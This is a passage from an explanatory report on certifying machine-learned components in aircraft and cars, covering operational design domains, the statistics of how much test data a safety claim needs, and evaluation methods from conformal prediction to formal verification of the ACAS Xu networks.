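The team tested methods in three stages. They first used small "toy" datasets to learn the tools and check their implementations. They then used larger datasets that they knew well, for tasks similar to the use cases, so they could judge whether a method's output made sense. Finally, they applied the most relevant methods to the use cases themselves, with data and models from Airbus's internal projects or from open sources. They included the middle stage partly because the use-case data was harder to access, even though an Airbus subsidiary was part of the team.

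The methods gave useful results for tables and pictures but not for speech. The team rejected few of them outright. Ideally, a method would isolate each factor the team had identified, but none could isolate even some of them. Most of the tools had been designed for other purposes. An empty area in a plot might mean that the team forgot to collect data on wet runways, that the combination cannot occur, or that the compression hid the relevant difference. Galibert and colleagues conclude that developers need to combine several methods with rigorous expert analysis.

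This is a significant limitation for a safety case, because no tested method produces a completeness score that an assessor could compare with a threshold. Two experts could reasonably disagree about the same dataset, and an outsider needs the data itself as well as the developer's summary to judge it independently. The finding covers only the methods and data that the project tested.

MLEAP also examined trained models, including mathematical limits on how much worse a network could perform on new data than on its training data. These limits were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. In the ACAS Xu case, two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data did not clearly improve performance on unseen data. The team also questioned what a target such as 95% accuracy means without information on the other 5%.

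Outsiders can check only part of this work, because the public version of the full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (MLEAP, 2024), omits details covered by the project's confidentiality terms. In its September 2026 overview, EASA still presents MLEAP as its research on data completeness and representativeness and mentions no successor.

### When nobody has written down the operating conditions

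So far the developer has started with an ODD and collected data to match. A researcher who receives an existing industrial dataset may get no ODD with it and have to infer one from the data. Times, locations and sensor settings show which conditions the company recorded, and a table of how often those conditions occur together shows where the data is thin. The combinations matter more than the range of each condition, because a dataset may include wet runways and low sun but no picture of both together.

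The result is a list of conditions for which evidence exists. It cannot show which conditions the component will meet in service, because the company may have recorded only on convenient days. It also leaves out anything nobody recorded. For example, smoke from a burning field might drift across a runway on a day reported as clear, and the picture would still fall within every known range. EASA calls such a case a novelty and attributes it to an incomplete description of the operational design domain (ODD). After analysing the case, the developer can add the missing parameter.

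A trained network can help to find such parameters, and MLEAP recommends using the network's behaviour alongside the ODD to improve the dataset. If the runway network fails mostly on concrete runways, for example, the surface material probably belongs in the specification. However, a developer could remove every condition in which the network fails, until the ODD describes the conditions the network can handle instead of those in which the aircraft must operate. EASA allows developers to stop refining the ODD once the component reaches its required performance, so it is even more important to compare the ODD independently with the operational domain.

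Because EASA does not specify tools or processes for defining an operational design domain (ODD), Werner developed a method that links the operational domain to the component's ODD and then to the individual neural networks. Someone reconstructing a missing specification would have to trace those links in reverse. Someone who knows the operation, such as a pilot or train driver, would then have to confirm that the recovered ranges match the conditions in which the equipment is used.

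## How much test data does a safety claim need?

A test set can be too small to support the developer's claim even if it covers the whole ODD, has accurate labels and does not overlap with the training data. The required size depends mainly on the failure rate the developer wants to rule out.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the runway camera fails on any given landing with probability *p*, and that landings do not influence each other. The probability that it completes *n* landings without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the failure probability is below *p*, the developer needs enough landings that a camera with a failure probability of *p* would rarely get through all of them:

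(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*, and therefore *n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3, and for small *p* the denominator is close to −*p*. The developer therefore needs about 3/*p* landings without a failure, a result known as the rule of three. For a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, the exact figure is 29,956 landings. For a limit of one failure in a billion hours, the developer needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years of continuous operation. The 95% is the probability that a camera exactly at the limit would fail the test, so such a camera would still pass one time in 20.

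A single failure considerably increases the number of landings needed. The probability of at most one failure in *n* landings is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. For small *p*, this is close to e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), where *m* = *np*. It falls to 5% when *m* is about 4.74, so the developer needs about 4.74/*p* landings.

| Claimed limit | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure | Trials with two failures |
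|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours | 4.7 billion hours | 6.3 billion hours |

These figures hold only if the developer fixes the size of the test in advance. Suppose the camera fails once in a test of 30,000 landings, and the developer then extends the test to 47,400. A camera whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two chances to pass. Its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%, so confidence is about 92%, not 95%.

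A camera that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. If its true failure probability is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 landings without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, the developer would need a test of about 194,000 landings that allows up to 12 failures. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests adding simulated tests in this situation, because labelling so many test cases is usually very time-consuming.

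An airline with 100 aircraft that each land five times a day makes 30,000 landings in 60 days. A university that charters one light aircraft for ten approaches a day would need more than eight years to fly as many.

### Why a large dataset may contain little evidence

Suppose a team tests the network on 10,000 independent, randomly chosen pictures, and that 0.5% of landings are on partly snow-covered runways. About 50 of the pictures will show such a runway. If the network gets all 50 right, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure probability in that condition is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about one landing in 17. To bring the limit down to 1 in 10,000, the network would have to get about 30,000 such pictures right, and the team would need about six million random pictures to find that many.

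The more often a network that misses the runway in one frame also misses it in other frames from the same landing, the less evidence those extra frames add. With *m* frames per landing and a correlation of *ρ* between the network's errors on any two of them, the variance of the average failure rate is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent frames, because each pair of frames from the same landing adds a covariance. Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Suppose the team has 300 frames from each of 100 landings, and the correlation is 0.5. The design effect is then 1 + 299 × 0.5 = 150.5, so the 30,000 frames estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 200 independent ones would.

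By the rule of three, 200 independent frames without a failure support an upper limit of 1.5% on the failure rate, compared with 0.01% for 30,000. A faster camera would barely help, since 3,000 frames per landing would still be equivalent to about 200 independent frames in total. The calculation also requires an estimate of the correlation between frames, which a test without failures cannot provide. Counting each landing as one trial is safer, and leaves 100 trials and a limit of about 3%.

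Both problems arose in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026), which tested whether lidar-based car detectors that keep wrong detections below a set limit in one condition, such as clear weather, also do so in another, such as rain. Counting each frame as independent gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons, but counting whole recorded sequences gave one in only 5.

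Their formula requires at least 368 sequences without a wrong detection to confirm a limit of 1%, because they allowed an error probability of 2.5% instead of 5%. For the final test they had 67 sequences from nuScenes, 9 to 12 of them with rain, and about 20 from KITTI. They could not add the 700 nuScenes sequences used to train the networks. Even when they counted frames instead of sequences, the settings that met the 1% limit in a new condition discarded at least 71% of the correct detections. A detector can meet a limit on wrong detections by ignoring most of the real cars, so an assessor needs to know both the rate of wrong detections and the share of correct detections discarded.

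### Why testing alone cannot support the strictest targets

For airliners, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this as a reasonable requirement. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. That probability implies about 100 million flight hours in total, a thirtieth of what the zero-failure rule requires. Even if the fleet had no failures in its whole life, its record would therefore not confirm the limit at 95% confidence.

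Testing before deployment produces far less evidence. If ten copies of a system run for a year without a failure, the result supports a limit of about one failure in 29,000 hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined the strictest case, in which a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that engineers would wait, on average, 1.1 million years to see a single failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

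Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take tens of thousands of years at best. The other was to run the tests faster than real time. This works for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight control system receives ten or more a second. A computer can quickly replay recorded landings for the runway camera, but this does not produce new ones.

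Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief and updates it as evidence arrives. If an assessor has no prior knowledge and sees a system run for *t*₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without one is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without one, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so for another million.

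The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016), which concerns autonomous cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than the 2013 American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Showing that the rate of reported crashes of any kind is no higher would take 1.6 million miles without a crash.

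Critics have objected to both the statistics and the fleet size. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND and others relied on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This objection does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact zero-failure formula. The RAND calculations that do use the Gaussian approximation involve more than 40 expected deaths, where it is reasonable.

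The objection about fleet size is stronger. RAND had calculated that its fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to measure the death rate to within 20%. In a mailing-list discussion, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that RAND was considering whether to allow a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers, while Jones was considering whether a vehicle already in widespread use had proved safe.

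Strigini's distinction seems right, and it limits what follows from the classic results. Testing before deployment can support a claim about a crash rate or a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but not a claim of one failure in a billion hours. It could support a claim about road deaths only if a company were already running a very large test fleet. Waymo had driven more than 100 million autonomous miles by early 2026, more than a third of the 275 million, but it drove many of them after it had begun carrying passengers. All of these calculations assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same.

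Aviation authorities avoid the problem for conventional software by requiring a rigorous development process instead of a failure probability. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) expects them to also require numerical targets for learned components. Developers can then make those targets achievable in several ways, each requiring different data.

### Lower targets and redundant systems

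A learned component can have a less strict target if something else is likely to catch its failures. British nuclear guidance cited by Littlewood and Strigini never let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms. Pai describes a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Because the pilots also look for the signs, a missed warning counts as a minor failure, and the sign detector's target is 2 failures in 10,000 flights. By the rule of three, about 15,000 independent flights without such a failure would be enough to support that target. Airlines and equipment makers are the most likely to have recordings of such flights, and airlines also have the incident reports that show how often pilots miss signs.

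Pai's system examines 12 successive images before it confirms a sign. Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the system needs at least 6 detections to confirm it. If the misses are independent, the system overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000. If they all come from a cause that lasts for the whole approach, such as low sun, it could overlook one sign in ten. The developer needs a dataset of complete sequences, rather than single images, to tell these cases apart.

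Redundancy between different sensors or programs has the same weakness, because its calculated benefit depends on failures being independent. The National Academies contrast the 97.0% accuracy of a leading network on ImageNet with the 99.9999999% that safety engineers commonly expect of a system, and conclude that the system's design has to close the gap, for instance by adding radar or lidar. If three programs fail independently, each on one input in a million, and the system fails only when at least two are wrong, it would fail on about 3 inputs in a trillion.

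Butler and Finelli show why testing cannot confirm that programs fail independently. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

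Different sensors may fail together less often than programs written to the same specification, but heavy rain can affect a camera and a lidar at once. To measure joint failures, an assessor needs synchronised recordings from all the sensors, and the company that assembles the vehicle or aircraft usually holds these. Some public driving datasets include such recordings, but nuScenes, for example, has only a few hours of them. An assessor would need the same kind of evidence for a runtime monitor, since the monitor has to work when the component it checks fails.

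### Evidence from before the test

An assessor rarely starts with no knowledge of a system. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recalculates RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death for an assessor who has some confidence, before any road testing, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. To support the same claim that the car is no worse than human drivers, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 69 million miles without a death, while one with 10% needs 476 million. The method uses the least favourable assumptions that fit the assessor's stated belief.

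The 90% is hard to justify. A record of successful products supports it less than it might appear to. Littlewood and Strigini use a standard formula in which a method that has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects has an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding again, which is 92% after ten successes. The formula assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and few companies have ten comparable learned components in long service. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence partly on simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. The evidence for the prior confidence is in design records, verification results and failure histories, which the manufacturer mostly holds. An outside researcher who has only the test recordings cannot check that confidence and may have to use the larger figure.

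### Testing rare conditions more often

Testers can plan flights that over-represent rare, dangerous conditions and then weight the results by how often those conditions really occur, which is a form of importance sampling. In the earlier example, 0.5% of landings were on snowy runways. Even if the camera failed on 2% of those landings, they would add only 1 in 10,000 to its overall failure probability. About 150 independent snowy landings without a failure are enough to support the claim that the camera fails on no more than 2% of snowy landings. Random sampling would take about 30,000 landings to include that many snowy ones.

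This saves effort only if the developer knows which conditions are dangerous. The other 99.5% of landings still need evidence, and a rare condition that nobody has identified gets no additional tests. An argument that combines many conditions also needs a higher confidence level for each. With 100 conditions and a total error probability of 5%, the rule of three becomes 7.6/*p*. The developer needs recordings of the rare conditions, from planned flights or an operator's archive, and the operator's figures on how often those conditions occur. Errors in these figures directly affect the result. For example, if snow were four times as common as the developer assumed, the 2% limit would allow snow to add 4 failures in 10,000 landings.

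### Data gathered in service

Once a system is in wide use, its operator can collect far more evidence than any test programme could. The component can also run in shadow mode, in which it processes live data but has no control over the vehicle. *CUBICS* (2026) describes how engineers can use such data to record successes and failures for each component in each type of situation and update an estimate of the failure probability. A runway camera could run in shadow mode on ordinary flights while the pilots land as usual. The developer would still need the correct answer for each landing, for instance from the aircraft's precise position and a survey of the runway.

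The evidence loses some of its value whenever the developer changes the component or the operator moves it to a new place. Zhao and colleagues also consider a car that has already covered the 69 million miles without a death when the company releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe, it must drive another 19 million fatality-free miles. At 80% confidence, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement. The same figures apply to a move to another city. To judge which figure is appropriate, an assessor needs the change history and the mileage for each version as well as the total, and normally only the manufacturer and the operator have those records.

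## How are learned components evaluated, and what data does each method need?

Engineers measure a learned component's failure rate on recorded landings. They also test it on altered recordings, simulate whole flights, monitor it in operation and, for some networks, prove mathematically that certain mistakes cannot happen. These methods need different data, and each can give a reassuring result even when its data are unrealistic.

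### Held-out tests and disturbed pictures

In a held-out test, the developer measures the network's error, for example the distance in pixels between each estimated runway corner and the marked one. An average can hide a few very bad estimates, so the developer should also report how often the error exceeds what the landing system can tolerate. The developer then repeats the calculation for each operating condition, which requires a record of the weather, light, distance and airport for every picture. Without that record, an assessor can calculate an overall score but cannot tell whether most failures came from, for example, wet runways in low sun.

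If an assessor breaks results down into 100 conditions and compares each condition's failure rate with the overall rate at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look unusual by chance even if the network performs equally well in all of them. The assessor needs new pictures from the conditions that look unusual to find out which problems are real.

A test set also loses value each time the developer uses it to choose between networks. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a network, each with a true failure rate of 5%, on the same 300 pictures. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best one will typically fail on about 8 pictures, an apparent failure rate below 3%. The developer would need new pictures to discover that the difference is due to luck.

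Robustness tests start from the same labelled pictures. The developer adds blur, rain or a change in brightness, increases the effect in steps, and records the level at which the error becomes unacceptable. These changes don't move the runway in the picture, so the original labels still apply and one labelled picture can serve for dozens of tests.

The hard part is choosing disturbances that resemble the real ones. Random noise differs from frame to frame, so averaging the estimates from 12 frames reduces its effect by a factor of about 3.5. A raindrop on the lens distorts the same part of the picture in every frame, so averaging does not reduce its effect. A network could therefore pass a test with random noise and fail in light rain. The developer needs recordings of real sensor faults and maintenance records that show how often those faults occur.

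### Simulated scenarios

A simulator can show how a component's outputs affect what happens next. A recording can't, because its pictures are fixed. If the camera system steers the aircraft to the left, for example, the runway should appear further to the right in the next picture. The simulator calculates the aircraft's new position and generates that picture. The developer varies the wind, the angle of descent, the height of the sun and the position of other traffic, and counts how often the aircraft lands safely. This tests the whole landing system, including in situations too dangerous to fly on purpose.

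Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen used this approach for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones, in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a large table of scores and ran it through millions of simulated encounters with different geometries and sensor noise. The network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency, and slightly worse on one operational measure. Comparing the network's answers with the table's could not have revealed this improvement, because every difference would have counted as an error.

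As with recorded landings, an unrealistic mix of conditions distorts the overall failure rate unless the developer reweights the results. The developer therefore needs records of real traffic and weather, measured sensor errors, and some real flights to compare with simulated ones. Camera systems have the added problem that simulated pictures differ from real ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

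Some evaluation has to continue in service because the component will meet conditions that nobody tested. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each image is and rejects those above a threshold. The score can be based on the network's confidence, the distance between its internal representation of the image and those of its training images, or a second model's estimate of how likely the image is.

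Researchers often compare detectors of unusual pictures at a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary ones. That setting would be useless in a cockpit because, at ten pictures a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one picture in 1,000 were unusual and the detector caught 95% of those, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

To show that there is no more than one false alarm in 1,000 landings, the developer would need about 3,000 ordinary landings without an alarm. The developer would also need realistic unusual inputs, such as closed runways, smoke and damaged lenses.

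The network does not necessarily get an unfamiliar image wrong. A detector of unfamiliar images may reject a freshly painted runway that the network handles well, and accept a familiar-looking wet runway on which the network fails.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a separate function that checks a learned component during operation and triggers a fallback when the component's output should not be trusted. It can include an out-of-distribution detector, and it can also check the output itself. For example, it can check that the four corners form a plausible runway shape, and that the estimated position agrees with satellite navigation and does not jump 50 metres between frames. The fallback might be to alert the pilot or to abandon the approach and climb away.

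A developer needs recordings of failures to measure how many a monitor catches. Suppose the network fails in 30 of 30,000 test landings and the monitor catches all 30. At 95% confidence, the monitor could still miss almost one failure in ten. Showing that it misses no more than 1% would take about 300 failures, or 300,000 landings at the same failure rate. A network that fails less often would need even more landings to produce that many failures. The developer can provoke failures by altering the input images, but a monitor that catches these may miss failures that occur naturally.

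Engineers also struggle to specify what a monitor should do. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with ten people who work on learned components for critical systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. Five had trouble defining the measurements and limits that should trigger a monitor. Four could treat the model only as a black box, in one case because a supplier did not want to reveal the details. Interviewees also mentioned that cars have limited computing power and that monitors throw away some correct detections. One wanted the safety case to rest on the model and the monitor together, not on the monitor alone.

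Ten interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, but the remark about the supplier shows that a company using a learned component may lack information an outside assessor would ask for.

### Explanation methods

Explanation methods try to identify what a network relied on. In a simple version, the analyst covers one patch of the image at a time and measures how far the network's estimates of the runway corners move. A heat map then marks the patches with the largest effect. If these are the approach lights instead of the runway's edges, the network may fail at airports without such lights.

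The heat map only suggests this explanation. Covering the lights with a grey patch produces a picture that no camera would take, and the network may be reacting to the patch rather than to the missing lights. To test this explanation, the developer needs real pictures of runways with and without approach lights in otherwise similar conditions. A few dozen might be enough to reveal a large effect, but a dataset collected for another purpose may not contain them.

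An assessor can check the explanation method by repeating it on a network with random weights. If the heat map hardly changes, it reflects the picture rather than what the network learned. Many methods require access to the weights, but the patch method requires only permission to run the network.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds an error margin to each answer and guarantees how often the margin will contain the true value. It works with any network, and the developer does not need to know how the errors are distributed.

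For the runway camera, the developer sets aside labelled calibration pictures that played no part in training. Each gets a score, for instance the largest distance in pixels between an estimated corner and the true one. With *n* calibration pictures and a permitted error rate of *α*, the developer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉

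where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 pictures and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950. If the 950th smallest score is 4 pixels, the system draws a circle with a radius of 4 pixels around every corner it estimates from then on.

The guarantee follows from ranking the score of one new picture together with the 999 calibration scores. If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 950th smallest calibration score, in which case all the true corners lie inside their circles. The guarantee is the same for any network, but a poor network gets wider margins than a good one.

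The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer could have drawn. With 999 pictures, the hit rate for one set will usually be between about 93.6% and 96.4%. This variation becomes important at strict error rates. For an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the formula requires at least 9,999 calibration pictures, and with that minimum the margin is the largest error among them. There is still a 37% chance that the true error rate for that set is worse than 1 in 10,000. To reduce this chance to 5%, the developer needs about 30,000 pictures, as many as the zero-failure rule requires.

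The guarantee holds only if the pictures used for calibration are like those seen in operation. More exactly, the pictures must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Suppose 10% of the calibration pictures show wet runways, and the margins contain the true value in 99% of dry pictures and 59% of wet ones. The average is the promised 95%. If 40% of landings in service are on wet runways, the average falls to 83%, and the method gives the pilot no warning. Successive frames from one landing also break the assumption, so the developer should count landings instead of frames.

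Calibrating separately for each condition would protect the wet landings. At a 5% error rate, the formula needs at least 19 examples per condition, though with only 19 the margin is the largest error seen and may be very wide. The developer must also know which condition applies at the time of landing.

Railway signals were an early application. In 2023, Andéol and colleagues, who built the dataset of 1,395 French railway pictures described earlier, compared several object detectors and chose the most promising. They then enlarged its boxes by an amount calculated from calibration pictures, so that the boxes would contain the signals at a chosen rate. In a second paper that year, they compared several versions of the method and added one based on conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, such as the share of a signal's area outside its box, instead of the rate of misses.

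Correcting a bounding box does not help when the detector misses a signal entirely, so a railway would need a separate guarantee for missed signals. The guarantee for boxes also does not cover conditions missing from the calibration images, and the team's dataset had such gaps.

More recent work uses conformal prediction to analyse networks that are too large for exact proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that two tools from Vanderbilt University, NNV and n2v, include such a method. The assumption is easier to satisfy here because the tool can draw all its inputs from the same specified region, but the guarantee is only probabilistic.

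Calling such a result a proof can be misleading. In the 2025 competition reported by Kaulen and colleagues, NNV classed 190 of 200 properties of image classifiers as proved, but another tool found counterexamples to 29 of the 200. At least 19 of NNV's answers were therefore wrong. If these wrong answers came from its conformal method, they show that a region can contain rare failures that random sampling misses.

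### ACAS Xu: from a table to a proof

Formal verification can prove that a property holds for every input in a region, including inputs that nobody has tested. The developer specifies the region and the property, such as "whenever another aircraft is directly ahead, the network recommends a turn". The verifier then proves the property, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. ACAS Xu became the standard test for these tools.

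Engineers first designed its turn advice as a table. The inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table scores five options: no warning, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. A version with far fewer entries still has 120 million combinations and needs more than 2 gigabytes. Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified aircraft computers could handle about 120 megabytes.

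A neural network could represent the reduced table in 2.4 megabytes. At first, it matched the table's turning advice in only 72–74% of cases, because the best and second-best options often have similar scores. Julian and colleagues changed the training to penalise errors more heavily when they could alter the order of the options, which raised the match rate to 90–94%. A later version used 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of vertical separation. Each has five inputs and 300 units, and together they take up less than 3 megabytes.

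Earlier certification work on the system had used 1.5 million simulated encounters. *Reluplex* (2017) points out that such tests cannot rule out faults between the tested points, and presents a verifier for the networks. Their units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were passing on their inputs, the rest of the problem would be linear and fairly easy. However, 300 units could have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these two states.

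The Reluplex program avoids trying every combination of unit states. It temporarily lets units break the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its two possible states only after five repairs. It also calculates limits on each unit's value, which often determine the unit's state without a split. After splitting about 10% of the units, the program could often determine the states of all the others.

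The team checked ten properties, four of them on many of the networks and six on a single network each. This gave 171 combinations of property and network. The program proved that the property held in 130 of them, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5. One proof for a single network took 50 hours. Because the program used rounded arithmetic, its proofs were not fully guaranteed to be correct.

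Of the 36 violations, 35 were of the same property, which requires that "no warning" never be the worst option when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. The team decided that these violations were acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advice. When a verifier finds a violation, someone who understands the operation still has to decide whether the property was right.

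### What verifiers can prove in 2026

The competitions use the same ten properties but check the first four on all 45 networks, which gives 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds each. In 2025, three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a violation in 47. Three tools also solved all of them in 2026. One of these, Vibecheck, came second overall. Its team had written it in two months, mainly with an AI coding assistant.

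Verifiers can now also handle much larger networks. The table shows some 2026 results for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

| Benchmark | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (5 inputs) | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Power flow in a grid | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, a photograph classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small object detector (pictures of 52 by 52 pixels) | 66 | 0 | 6 |
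| Small vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Difficult cases from classifiers trained to be provable | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Collins Aerospace network (1.2 million inputs) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The power-flow benchmark was in the secondary track in 2025 and has since moved to the main track. The Collins Aerospace benchmark is still in the secondary track, and no tool proved any of its properties.

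The traffic-sign results show that a classifier can score well on a held-out test and still fail verification against small changes to its input. Two of the three classifiers got more than 95% of German test pictures right, yet the verifier found small changes that misled the classifiers in most of the selected cases. Training a network to be provable helps but reduces its accuracy. One such network classified 83.5% of its test pictures correctly, and a verifier could prove for only 66.0% that small changes would not alter the answer.

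Verifiers are also sometimes wrong. In 2026, eight tools gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample, including α,β-CROWN, which did so only once. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, compared with 123 for the winner. The benchmark's creators had removed problems for which they found a counterexample, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would also have scored 200. Ladner and colleagues hope tools will eventually supply proofs that others can check.

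In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another because the computers rounded numbers differently. The organisers now run every counterexample on a fixed software setup, but an aircraft's computer may round differently from that setup.

### Safety nets

Proving ten properties does not show that the ACAS Xu networks give the right advice everywhere. To build a safety net against errors, the developer runs the network on every entry in the original table and puts each entry the network gets wrong into a small correction table. In operation, the system checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

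In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS X family. The horizontal one has about 2.2 million table entries and the vertical one about 36.5 million. In the best designs, the networks gave the right advice for at least 97% of entries. With the correction tables included, the horizontal system was almost 1,000 times smaller than its original table, and the vertical one more than 10 times smaller.

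The team used the whole table for training, validation and testing. The table lists every case the system has to reproduce, so memorising it is the aim, whereas for a camera-based system this overlap would make the test meaningless. The guarantee applies only to the table's grid points. Real distances and angles usually fall between them, so the guarantee would carry over only if the system rounded its inputs to the nearest point, as the original ACAS Xu table did. Even then, the system would be only as safe as the table, and the horizontal version assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

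Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier safety net for ACAS Xu that covered continuous regions instead of points. Its developers divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes, tried to prove that the network agreed with the table throughout each box, and stored the boxes where the proof failed. Neither version would work for the runway camera, which has no such table.

### Why a proof still needs camera pictures

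ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can describe an encounter by giving a range for each one. An image of a wet runway at dusk can't be described by giving a range for each pixel. If every pixel could take any value, the inputs to verify would include random noise and runways in every position, and no useful property would hold for all of them. Verification therefore requires a definition of which images count as realistic, and the competition benchmarks define this in several ways.

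Most image benchmarks start with a picture from a dataset and allow small changes to its pixels. For the vision transformers, each colour value could change by one step on a scale of 256. The resulting region contains an enormous number of pictures that a person could hardly tell apart. A picture of a wet runway lies far outside the region around a picture of the same runway when dry, so the developer needs labelled pictures of both.

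Another benchmark, MetaRoom, uses dense three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how the picture would change if the camera moved. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft camera could easily vibrate by more than that, and the developer would need scans of real runways to make the same calculation for landings.

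The taxiing benchmark replaces the dataset with its generative model, whose four inputs are the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Nine tools solved all 60 of the benchmark's problems in 2026.

Such a proof covers every picture the generative model can produce, but no others. If the developer trained the model only on dry taxiways, the proof provides no evidence about wet ones. An assessor would have to compare the model's output with real pictures from across the ODD, which requires much the same data as a held-out test. The proof does give stronger evidence for the pictures it covers.

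The table lists the data each method would need for the runway camera or, in the case of safety nets, for a collision-avoidance system.

| Method | Data required | How unrealistic data mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out testing by condition | Labelled pictures not used in development, with the conditions of each | The average hides failures in rare or missing conditions |
| Robustness tests | Labelled pictures, and recordings of real sensor disturbances | The network passes with artificial noise and fails in rain |
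| Simulated scenarios | Records of traffic and weather, measured sensor errors, real flights for comparison | The wrong mix of scenarios gives the wrong failure rate |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Thousands of ordinary landings, and realistic unusual inputs | Obviously strange inputs make the detector look good |
| Runtime monitors | Recordings of the component's failures, with data from the other sensors | Artificial failures may be easier to catch than natural ones |
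| Safety nets | A complete table of correct answers | The system reproduces any errors in the table |
| Explanation methods | Pictures that differ in one feature, and often the network's weights | The network reacts to the alteration itself |
| Conformal prediction | Labelled calibration pictures from the conditions of use | The hit rate falls without warning |
| Formal verification | The network and written properties; for cameras, also pictures, scans or a validated generative model | The proof covers pictures that the camera will not meet and omits those it will |

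## Why do companies withhold the data, and when can the law open it?

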